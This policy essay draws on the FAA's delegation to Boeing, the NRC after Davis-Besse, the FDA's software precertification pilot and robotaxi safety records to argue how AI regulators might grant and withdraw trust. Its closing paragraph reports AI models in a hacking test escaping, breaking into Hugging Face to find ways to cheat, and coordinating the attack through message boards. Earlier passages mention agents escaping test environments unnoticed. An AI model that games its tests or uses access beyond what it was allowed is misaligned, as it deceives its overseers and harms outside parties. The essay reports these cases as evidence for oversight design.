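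By then, the FAA had delegated even the review of MCAS safety documents, which it had originally kept for itself. It certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA warned airlines but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

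### Capture, complacency, lost expertise and concealment

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), which audits the FAA, largely agreed. Its *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) reports that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but that the process left the FAA with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. For example, the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover adding new technology to an existing aircraft model.

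The best-documented problem is the FAA's lack of expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they knew too little about MCAS, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The FAA's Boeing office had two technical staff for each Boeing program, and some were new. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the FAA therefore couldn't properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS.

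The panel thought FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have noticed that it could overpower the plane's other controls. But engineers who stop doing a job gradually lose the ability to check someone else's work. The FAA's engineers also had little time, because they had to certify some parts of Boeing's aircraft themselves while overseeing Boeing's work on the rest.

Boeing also concealed information that could have partly made up for this lack of expertise. At least six versions of an internal document mentioned the ten-second simulator result. At least four authorized representatives knew about it, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule specifically required them to. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted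 one of them.

The MAX also had an alert meant to tell pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing realized that the alert didn't work on most of the fleet. It planned to wait until 2020 to fix the software, and an authorized representative consented. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the faulty alert and had not told the FAA or its customers about the fault. AI developers may likewise discover problems that no rule specifically requires them to report. A regulator that delegates tests to a developer should require the developer's staff to report any result that contradicts a safety claim, even if the regulator didn't ask for the test.

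There is also evidence of regulatory capture, a term the House committee used. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the department that certifies aircraft thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the staff who received the survey answered it, and managers can have good reasons to overrule specialists.

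Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and House Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Senate Commerce Committee, which then had a Republican chairman, also found improper influence. It reported that Boeing had interfered in simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. By then 346 people had died, so nobody involved could have thought the risk was remote.

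Complacency is harder to prove, since people rarely record that they skipped a check because nothing had gone wrong recently. The House committee concluded that aviation's good safety record had made both Boeing and the FAA overconfident. That is plausible, but Boeing's failure to reassess MCAS after the redesign could have come from complacency or from pressure to finish on time, as managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

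### The case for delegating anyway

Defenders of delegation can point to its record. The FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years. The death rate on US commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades to 2018, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told foreign regulators that there were 90 million flights in the latter period.

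The safety record of US airlines is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about recent delegation than it seems. Many of the planes flying in those years had received their type certificates long before 2009, when Boeing began appointing its own representatives. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also prevented deaths. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people in an aircraft the FAA had approved, but both happened abroad, so the US airlines' record remained almost perfect. An AI regulator that counted only harm in its own country could likewise judge a developer safer than it is.

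The argument about staff is stronger. To replace Boeing's 1,500 representatives one for one, the FAA would need to hire more than 30 times as many people as worked in its Boeing office, and it would have to recruit many of them from Boeing. Even if fewer people could do the job full time, they would understand a new design less well than the engineers who had worked on it for years.

The FAA could more realistically delegate less of the most important work. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors criticized a plan to cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They warned that spot checks after approval would probably miss unsafe features and that fixing planes already in service would be expensive. The unions had an interest in protecting jobs, but the MAX soon became a good example of what they had warned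 about.

To delegate selectively, a regulator must be able to tell which parts of a product are new. Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a small addition to an old system. If new AI models needed government tests and updates didn't, developers would have a similar reason to describe a powerful model as a minor update. The regulator should therefore decide for itself whether a model is new, based on how the developer trained it and what it can do.

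### Withdrawing trust in steps

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law makes it illegal to interfere with authorized representatives or put undue pressure on them. Under the law, the FAA must approve each representative, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The act also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had required the FAA to speed up certification, partly by delegating as fully as possible.

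Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that a new law allows larger fines for unduly pressuring representatives. It also describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases in which the FAA accused Boeing of doing so. Boeing earned more than $80 billion in gross profit between 2010 and 2015, so even a fine ten times larger would have been a small expense.

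In 2021, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General still doubted that the FAA could identify serious new risks at Boeing. The office also found that Boeing's system didn't give enough independence to the employees who do certification work for the FAA, HSToday reported. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

The FAA never withdrew Boeing's overall authorization. It instead took back particular tasks and later returned them:

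| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Took over the final airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX planes |
| 2022 | Took over the final certificates for 787s because of quality problems in production |
| January 2024 | Limited production of the 737 MAX, to 38 a month, after a panel blew out in flight |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue final certificates for both aircraft in alternate weeks |
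| July 2026 | Let Boeing issue all of these certificates again |

It was odd for the FAA to respond to the crashes by taking over the final certificates. The two planes crashed because of their design, and FAA inspectors checking them against that design would still have approved them. Boeing continued to make many design findings. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorization in 2022 and 2025, for three years each time, though Boeing had wanted five in 2022.

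The takeover didn't prevent the next serious failure either. On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that others could repair rivets, and that Boeing had put it back without the four bolts that secure it. The FAA had issued this plane's airworthiness certificate itself. By the time of the final check, the cabin wall would have hidden the missing bolts.

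An AI regulator that lost confidence in a developer could also take over the wrong check. If the developer's engineers had ignored a warning during training, government staff might not discover this by repeating the final safety tests. Before taking over a check, the regulator would need to find out where the failure began.

Seven weeks after the blowout, an expert panel that Congress had required in the 2020 law reported on safety culture at Boeing. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had reorganized the supervision of its authorized representatives, which made retaliation harder, but managers could still influence the representatives' pay and chances of being laid off. These findings gave the FAA another reason to be cautious about returning work to Boeing, although the panel hadn't set out to investigate the blowout.

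The production limit was more useful than taking over the certificates. It cost Boeing money every month without grounding planes that airlines needed, and the FAA could relax it gradually. By summer 2026 the limit had risen to 47 planes a month. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many customers may use a model whose developer had skipped safety tests, a penalty harsher than a small fine but milder than a ban.

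### How the FAA restored Boeing's authority

Boeing regained the authority to certify its own jets as airworthy on 20 July (Corry, 2026, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*). The FAA returned it after an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*) and after finding that its own inspectors and Boeing's, working in alternate weeks, were reaching similar conclusions (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

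This was much better than restoring trust after a fixed period or in return for a promise, because the FAA first watched Boeing do the specific task to be delegated. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, also argued that government inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The missing bolts suggest that this would be a good use of their time.

However, the two groups of inspectors checked different planes. At the permitted production rates, each probably checked around 200 MAX jets in those ten months. If one plane in a thousand left the factory with a defect as serious as the missing bolts, each group would have had only about an 18% chance of receiving such a plane. The groups could therefore reach similar results even if neither was able to find rare defects. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, and they may become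 less careful now that the comparison has stopped.

An AI regulator could improve on this by having its own examiners and the developer's staff test the same model separately. It could also plant known flaws in a test copy and see who finds them. After restoring the developer's authority, it could keep repeating a few tests without telling the developer in advance which ones.

### A hole in a well-rated reactor

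In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle on top of the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. No one had been hurt, but boric acid leaking from the cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick was still holding in the high-pressure water.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had considered the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer. GAO concluded in 2004 that this reputation had led the NRC to conduct fewer inspections and ask fewer questions. Unlike in Boeing's case, a good reputation had directly earned the company lighter oversight. NRC inspectors at the plant had seen boric acid deposits and clogged air filters but hadn't recognized them as signs of dangerous corrosion.

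The NRC could also have shut the plant down sooner. In late 2001, it worried that nozzles at plants like Davis-Besse might be cracking, and its staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year for an inspection. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion.

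FirstEnergy was partly responsible for what the NRC didn't know. In a 2006 agreement with prosecutors, it admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the reactor and agreed to pay $28 million. More frequent visits might not have helped if inspectors had only read the company's records, because someone who understood corrosion needed to look at the lid.

### Extra inspections above a fixed minimum

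The NRC introduced a new inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process, in 2000. According to an NRC commissioner, the previous system for rating plants had been inconsistent and too subjective. Under the new one, every plant gets the same baseline inspection. Inspectors grade the problems they find as green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing danger, and the NRC uses the same colors for statistics that plants report about themselves.

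A plant with only green results gets just the baseline inspections. A white result brings an extra inspection, and more serious or repeated problems bring larger ones. In the worst cases, the NRC can order a plant to shut down. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would treat AI developers similarly.

Davis-Besse had only green results when workers found the hole, so the system had given the NRC no reason to add inspections. A fixed minimum of inspections prevents a regulator from ignoring a trusted company, but the regulator's inspectors still have to recognize the problems they see.

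The baseline stayed fairly steady for most of the next 25 years, starting at 2,165 hours a year for each site and later falling to about 2,000. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes a March 2026 vote that, together with other recent and proposed changes, cuts those hours by 38%. More than 1,200 hours a year will remain, according to *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* by NEI, the industry's lobbying group, and the NRC can still add more if a plant does badly. Two NRC inspectors will continue to work at each plant.

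The NRC justified the cut by pointing to 25 years of safe operation and to time-consuming inspections that found very little. A law and an executive order also required it to make oversight more efficient. The cut applies to every plant, so individual plants haven't earned it. A plant that has narrowly avoided white findings for years gets the same lower baseline as the best plant in the country.

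Some inspections are probably a waste of time, and inspectors could use those hours better elsewhere. But an inspection that finds nothing may still prevent problems, because staff know that someone will check their work. The plants also built their good record under about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so that record can't show how they will perform with 1,200.

The NRC is also raising the threshold for recording minor problems. This may save paperwork, but plants will have cleaner records even if they are no safer. Anyone who later uses those records to argue for another cut in oversight will need to correct for the higher threshold.

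Two of the changes look risky in light of Davis-Besse. The NRC will inspect remotely when it considers documents and interviews sufficient, but FirstEnergy's documents were misleading. According to NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the commissioners also decided to keep the team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, but only every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope. Obadina and Siwy, in *Inspection Procedure Changes*, put this inspection at 35 hours a year. It may have the best chance of catching another operator that leaves a leak unrepaired.

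The NRC is cutting security inspections even more, to about half their previous resources, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The NRC now runs mock attacks to test each plant's guards, but by 2028 plant operators will run these drills while the NRC watches, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The operators will have a reason to make the drills easy, as AI developers would if a regulator let them design the attacks that test their defenses against theft.

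In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, senators questioned whether the NRC had adequately studied the combined effect of all its recent changes on safety. The accident record is unlikely to show that effect soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the changes doubled the yearly risk of a serious accident at each of about 94 American reactors, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The country would still have an 83% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 91% before. The NRC could have learned more by first reducing inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants, then sending teams to examine every plant equally thoroughly.

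### What accident reports leave out

Investigators can use documents and interviews to show how a disaster happened. Boeing's records show that authorized representatives can know about a danger without telling the regulator, and GAO's work on Davis-Besse shows that a good reputation can make inspectors less curious. Neither case shows how often these problems occur at trusted companies, because investigators seldom examine companies that haven't had an accident.

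The House committee investigated Boeing's delegation program but not those of other manufacturers, so it had no survey from a company with a better safety record to compare with Boeing's. That comparison matters because if staff felt undue pressure in nine out of ten aircraft programs that led to a crash, but also in nine out of ten that didn't, the pressure would not seem to explain the crashes.

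Boeing was not the only manufacturer to approve most of its own certification work, so heavy delegation alone doesn't usually lead to disaster. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review noticed that the FAA had also let Boeing approve many of its own certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will prove that its design is safe. The panel didn't think this was a widespread practice, though it hadn't studied other companies thoroughly. Letting a company choose how to prove its own safety may be more dangerous than letting it carry out tests that a regulator has chosen.

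The NRC could make a better comparison after Davis-Besse because it had other reactors of the same general type examined. Some had cracked nozzles, but none had a comparable hole. This suggested that cracks were common and that FirstEnergy had handled them unusually badly.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records and already knew that MCAS had caused the crashes. Boeing's engineers must have raised many other concerns that turned out to be harmless, and the FAA could not have treated them all as emergencies. But this doesn't excuse Boeing for withholding its own pilot's "catastrophic" result from the FAA.

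An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by occasionally investigating a release that went well. It could choose a model at random, read the developer's internal messages about safety tests, and interview the people who objected to the release. If it found ignored warnings there too, it would learn that they are common and that the developer may have been lucky. The House investigation took 18 months, so the regulator would have to examine fewer decisions, perhaps starting with every test result the developer chose not to report.

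## A pilot that tried to precertify medical software developers

An airliner's design can stay in service for decades, but software companies often change their products every few weeks. In July 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot to test whether it could oversee medical software better by judging the company first and the product second. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson, Healthcare Dive reported.

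No regulator has come closer than the FDA to testing whether software developers can earn lighter oversight. But the FDA closed its pilot in September 2022 without precertifying anyone, and every product in it still went through ordinary review, so the pilot produced no evidence about whether lighter oversight makes companies complacent or their products less safe. It tested the earlier question of whether a regulator can reliably recognize a trustworthy software company.

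### How a company would have earned trust

The pilot concerned software that does a medical job by itself, such as a program that looks for tumors in a scan. The FDA set out its design in a working model, *Software Precertification Program* (2019). It had four parts:

1. **Excellence appraisal.** FDA staff, or later an accredited private body, would judge the company on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture" of looking for problems.
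2. **Review determination.** The company would classify its product's risk, based on how serious the patient's condition was and how much the medical decision relied on the software. The FDA would confirm the classification and decide whether the product needed review.
3. **Streamlined review.** For riskier products, reviewers would examine clinical results, hazards and security. They would skip most documents about how the company develops software in general, because the appraisal had covered that.
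4. **Monitoring in use.** The company would track its product's accuracy, security and effects on patients after release, and share its analyses with the FDA.

Trusted status would have two levels. Level 1 would be for companies that passed the appraisal with a limited track record, and Level 2 for those that passed with a proven one. Companies at both levels could release the lowest-risk products without review, and Level 2 companies could also release some moderate-risk products without it. Companies at either level could make minor changes without review to even the riskiest software, such as a program that diagnoses a life-threatening condition.

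The FDA planned to reappraise a company after a merger, a major reorganization or recurring safety problems, whereas Ofsted had no such rule when exempt schools became academies. But the FDA might also wait longer between appraisals if a company's monitoring results were good.

Companies would have had a lot of influence over their own appraisals, because they would have defined the business unit that the FDA appraised and proposed many of the measures of its performance. The FDA wanted to be flexible because a startup and a multinational work differently. But this flexibility carried the same risk as the early customs visits, whose sites companies had helped to choose.

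One of the FDA's examples shows how a company could choose poor measures. The imagined company wanted more people to use its software, so it judged how well it learned from customers by how quickly it released changes and by the ratio of positive to negative reactions to new features. A program that wrongly reassured every patient might score well on both measures.

### Testing the idea on old applications

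The FDA first tried its streamlined review on applications it had already reviewed. *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019) reports that the agency chose these at random from different product areas. Staff cut each application down to the parts that a streamlined review would include and added a mock appraisal summary, which they had written from visits to the nine companies and public comments. Experienced reviewers then said whether they could reach a decision with this material.

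The FDA reported in mid-2019 that they generally could, and it called the material "sufficient" for a review. But it didn't say how many applications it had used or how often the reviewers' decisions matched the original ones. The summary was also made up, so the test couldn't show whether a real appraisal would have revealed anything about the company behind each product.

The final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), was less encouraging. Reviewers could use either a short statement that a company had passed or a detailed account of its appraisal, but any level of detail in between raised more questions than it answered. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, notes that a detailed account might take as much work as the documents it replaced. A short statement would save time but require the reviewer to trust the appraisal.

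### Mock appraisals and hidden documents

The FDA also appraised real companies. A team of at least five specialists, including software, clinical and compliance experts, spent three or four days on each appraisal. For a team of five, that is 15 to 20 person-days, not counting preparation. At that rate, appraising six frontier developers twice a year would take about one full-time employee's worth of work, so staffing needs alone would not rule out the method for AI.

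For new products, the FDA planned a better comparison, described in a separate test plan also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019). The company would submit a full application, and FDA staff would hide the parts that the appraisal was supposed to replace. An independent team would try to reach a decision and ask for any hidden parts it needed. The FDA would then make its official decision using the full application. The first product to enter the pilot was Somryst, Pear Therapeutics' treatment for chronic insomnia.

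In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA reported that the hidden information reviewers needed to reach a comparable result varied, and that it was still investigating why. Reviewers may have had different habits, or some products may have needed more explanation than others. Lenz notes that industry had complained for years about inconsistent use of information in ordinary reviews. If those complaints were right, the FDA was comparing its new method with an inconsistent benchmark.

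The FDA also set a weak standard of success. It would consider its model confirmed once the model stayed unchanged over several applications. But a process can be stable and still approve unsafe products. To test for that, the FDA would have needed to include products with known faults and see whether reviewers caught them. Instead, it planned to rely next on products it had already authorized.

With only nine companies, the pilot couldn't have settled the question of safety anyway. If each company had released one product without review, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures even if the true failure rate were 28%. The nine had also volunteered, so the FDA learned little about whether its appraisers would recognize a bad company. FDA officials disagreed on how much they had learned. In the mid-2019 update, the FDA said the appraisals had "confirmed" that they gave a comprehensive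 view of a company. In September, Shuren (2019), the head of the FDA's device center, said in *U.S. FDA Update* only that the appraisals could give such a view, and that the FDA needed more of them "to reach firm conclusions".

### Why the FDA gave up

In its final report, the FDA blamed the law for much of the trouble. US agencies need special approval to request identical information from ten or more people or companies, which is why the pilot had only nine companies. The FDA also could not make those companies provide anything beyond what existing law required.

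The FDA had planned to test its approach through De Novo, a route for authorizing new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device. Few of the nine companies' products were suitable, so the FDA could not test the approach on many products. It also could not confine the approach to the volunteers, because De Novo creates rules for a whole type of device. If the FDA had authorized a volunteer's product on the condition that the company share certain data, later makers of similar products would have had to meet that condition too.

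New legislation could fix those problems, but measuring excellence would still be difficult. The FDA collected 250 indicators and metrics from the companies, the public and published research, on matters such as complaints, defects, security and how often a company had to withdraw an update. It began the appraisals without fixed criteria so that it could learn which ones to use. As a result, the findings were too vague to support regulatory decisions, and the FDA struggled to combine information from different companies into a repeatable method.

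The FDA observed that companies with good products relied on such indicators, but it published no test of whether companies that scored well went on to make safer products than companies that scored badly. It assumed that rigorous processes produce safe software. That is reasonable in general, but a regulator also needs to know which of 250 numbers to look at and how good a number must be before a company deserves fewer checks. The FDA also had trouble finding measures of whether software improved patients' health, which matters more than whether it crashes.

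The report's most useful conclusion for AI is that an appraisal of a company can replace only part of a product review. One appraisal could cover the company's general development process, so reviewers wouldn't have to examine it again for every product. But for moderate-risk products as a group, an appraisal could not replace a review of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. The FDA also wasn't ready to say which low-risk products could rely on an appraisal alone.

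An AI regulator could also test its appraisals better, even with few companies to assess. After visiting a developer, examiners could write down which safeguards they expect to fail. A separate team that hasn't seen the predictions could then try to break every safeguard. With fifty safeguards at each of six developers, the regulator could check 300 predictions instead of comparing six overall scores.

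### The critics and the FDA's answers

The lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson had warned the FDA for years that it lacked the legal authority for the program. The FDA acknowledged in 2019 that it might need new powers to fully carry out the program, but went ahead under existing law. In Al-Faruque (2022), *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, Thompson says the FDA wasted time and money on a plan it should have known was unworkable, and blames the industry for encouraging the agency. He also worries that the FDA will ask Congress for too much discretion.

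Thompson, who mostly represents established companies, thought the appraisals would put newcomers at a disadvantage because older companies have more data to show. The FDA's answer was Level 1, which a company could reach without ever having sold a medical product. Newcomers could get some of the benefits immediately, but they would still face reviews that Level 2 companies could skip.

Others asked how long precertification would last and whether appraisers would treat companies consistently. The FDA replied that the status would not last indefinitely, and pointed to the events that would trigger a new appraisal. It also promised to apply the same principles to every company, but its final report suggests that it never worked out how to do so.

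Steve Silverman, a former head of compliance at the FDA's device center, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves another try with more help from Congress. But the FDA already has a simpler way to save time on low-risk products, based on the product rather than the company. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that the FDA often doesn't expect companies to submit low-risk tools, such as medication reminders, for review.

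### Approving a change before it happens

Thompson preferred an idea from a 2019 FDA paper on medical AI. A company would describe in advance how its software might change and how it would test each change. If the FDA approved the plan, the company could make those changes without another review. The FDA had already approved some products this way, and Congress explicitly authorized these plans, known as predetermined change control plans, in December 2022, three months after the pilot ended.

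Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on scans from more hospitals, but release the new version only if the new version catches at least 95% of strokes in a separate set of test scans and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans. If the company wants the software to find tumors as well, it must go back to the FDA.

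This avoids the problem that made the pilot fail, because the FDA only has to decide whether a particular change would be safe if it passed particular tests, and doesn't have to measure a company's culture. A startup can get a plan approved with its first product, and a long record of excellent products doesn't earn a company an exemption for its next one.

The FDA still has to trust the company to run the tests honestly and stay within the plan. Like Boeing with the 737 MAX, a company could present a major change as a minor one. It could also keep testing new versions until one passed. If each of ten inadequate versions had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. A good plan should limit repeated attempts or require fresh test data, and inspectors should be able to see the failed tests.

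Such plans would suit some changes to frontier AI models. A developer might get advance permission to block newly discovered ways around a safeguard, provided the model then passed the same safety tests as before. But a plan for the next big training run would be almost meaningless, because the developer can't predict everything the new model will be able to do. It also can't promise to limit a general-purpose model to one use, as the maker of the stroke software can with its product.

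### A second attempt at trusting companies

In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA for something closer to precertification. Most radiology AI products need 510(k) clearance, for which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices* (Serebrov, 2026) reports that Harrison.ai wanted the FDA to exempt certain diagnostic software from this requirement if its maker already had clearance for a similar kind of device and a robust plan for monitoring the new one. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the company argued US rules were burdensome and led manufacturers to offer Americans limited versions of their products.

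This would have been a much easier test than the pilot's, since a single clearance would replace an appraisal. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including ones with novel designs, as well as small improvements to old ones. The American College of Radiology (ACR) suggested an additional check, which was to accredit the medical practices that use AI so that each would test how well a product worked locally.

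The FDA denied the exemption request for radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026, citing varying performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring products after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA also doubted whether a clearance showed that a manufacturer was proficient, or even experienced, in the processes used to develop the device, since the company might, for example, have bought it from someone else. The FDA suggested that manufacturers use change control plans instead.

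In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes assessing these devices somewhat as medical authorities assess doctors, starting with tests of what the devices can do. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) notes that the devices would also need rigorous monitoring after release because their outputs vary and they change over time. The proposal applies the idea of a professional license to the product, not the company.

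The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That could work for software whose mistakes are frequent and easy for doctors to notice. It would work poorly for a frontier model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because the first sign of a mistake could be an attack. If the developer had published the model's weights, it also couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

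## What the safety records of AI developers can show

The FDA tried to judge software companies by examining their staff and procedures, and never settled on what to measure. An AI regulator might hope to avoid that problem by looking at what each developer has done. A developer's safety record could include its incidents, the commitments it has kept, its models' test results, its grades from outside groups, and how openly it admits failures.

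### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a developer has released n models and none of them has caused a disaster. If every release carried the same risk, p, and the releases were independent of each other, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound on the risk, which is roughly

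p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The exact figures are slightly lower when n is small:

| Clean releases | 95% upper bound on the risk per release |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty clean releases therefore rule out only risks above roughly 14% per release. The true risk could be far lower, but a regulator can't learn that from the record. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean releases, or 300 years for a developer that releases ten models a year. Even at a risk of one in a thousand, six developers each releasing ten models a year would cause a disaster about every 17 years. A regulator could gather data faster by combining the developers' records, but the total would show the industry's average risk, not which developer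 deserves fewer checks.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every failure. That is reasonable for a disaster that kills people, but not for a theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or for an agent that escapes a test environment without obvious signs. If a developer would notice only half of such failures, twenty clean releases rule out only risks above 28%.

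An AI developer's releases also differ in capability and aren't independent of one another. Its first twenty models may have been too weak in biology to help anyone build a weapon. If the twenty-first is capable enough, the developer's record on that danger starts with that model. Models from one company tend to share safeguards. If one filter protects all twenty models and attackers haven't yet found its flaw, the same piece of luck has kept all twenty safe.

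A regulator could count conversations instead of releases, because a popular model handles enough of them to measure how often it gives dangerous advice or users get around its safeguards. But conversations aren't independent either. A weakness can cause no harm in a billion conversations, and then thousands of people can exploit it on the day someone publishes it.

### Why robotaxis are different

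Robotaxis repeat much the same task over millions of miles, so their safety records can be informative. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own comparison, it had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 82% fewer involving any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% figure implies about 3 serious crashes instead of 58, a difference too large to be explained by chance. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the upper bound on Waymo's true rate of serious crashes is about a seventh of the human rate.

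Waymo chose its own methods, so an outside check is useful. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where data were limited, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

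Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, as analysts have pointed out (Quartz, 2026), so their safety record is weak evidence of how they would do elsewhere. The record is also still limited as evidence about deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a robotaxi company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, by the statistical rule of three, that its rate was lower. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so its older miles were driven by a somewhat different version.

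AI developers lack most of what makes Waymo's safety record useful. A crash usually leaves damaged cars and sometimes injured people, and federal rules require robotaxi companies to report it. Waymo's crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, that were serious enough for a police report, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage. To compare AI developers' incidents, a regulator would similarly need to know how heavily people use each developer's models.

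The Cruise case also illustrates a risk of letting companies keep their own records. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The department said Cruise had shown its officials the video only up to the first stop, but Cruise said it had shown them the whole video.

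Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. In 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

Cruise would have struggled to hide this for long, because the crash happened on a public street and badly injured someone. When an AI agent escapes from a test inside a company's own computers, there may be no witness outside the company.

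### What California's incident reports have shown

California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. So far, the public has learned nothing from these reports. They can't be obtained through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The agency shares them with legislators and the governor, but may redact them first.

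The agency's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law calls for anonymized and aggregated information, so outsiders won't be able to use the summary to compare developers. The incident reports will be brief. Under the text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, they cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. They don't have to include the number of people or agents using the model, so even the agency may be unable to calculate how often incidents happen.

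The best-known AI incident of 2026 may not appear in the summary. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped the test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, and that they coordinated the attack through message boards. The local news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and 700 joined the attack.

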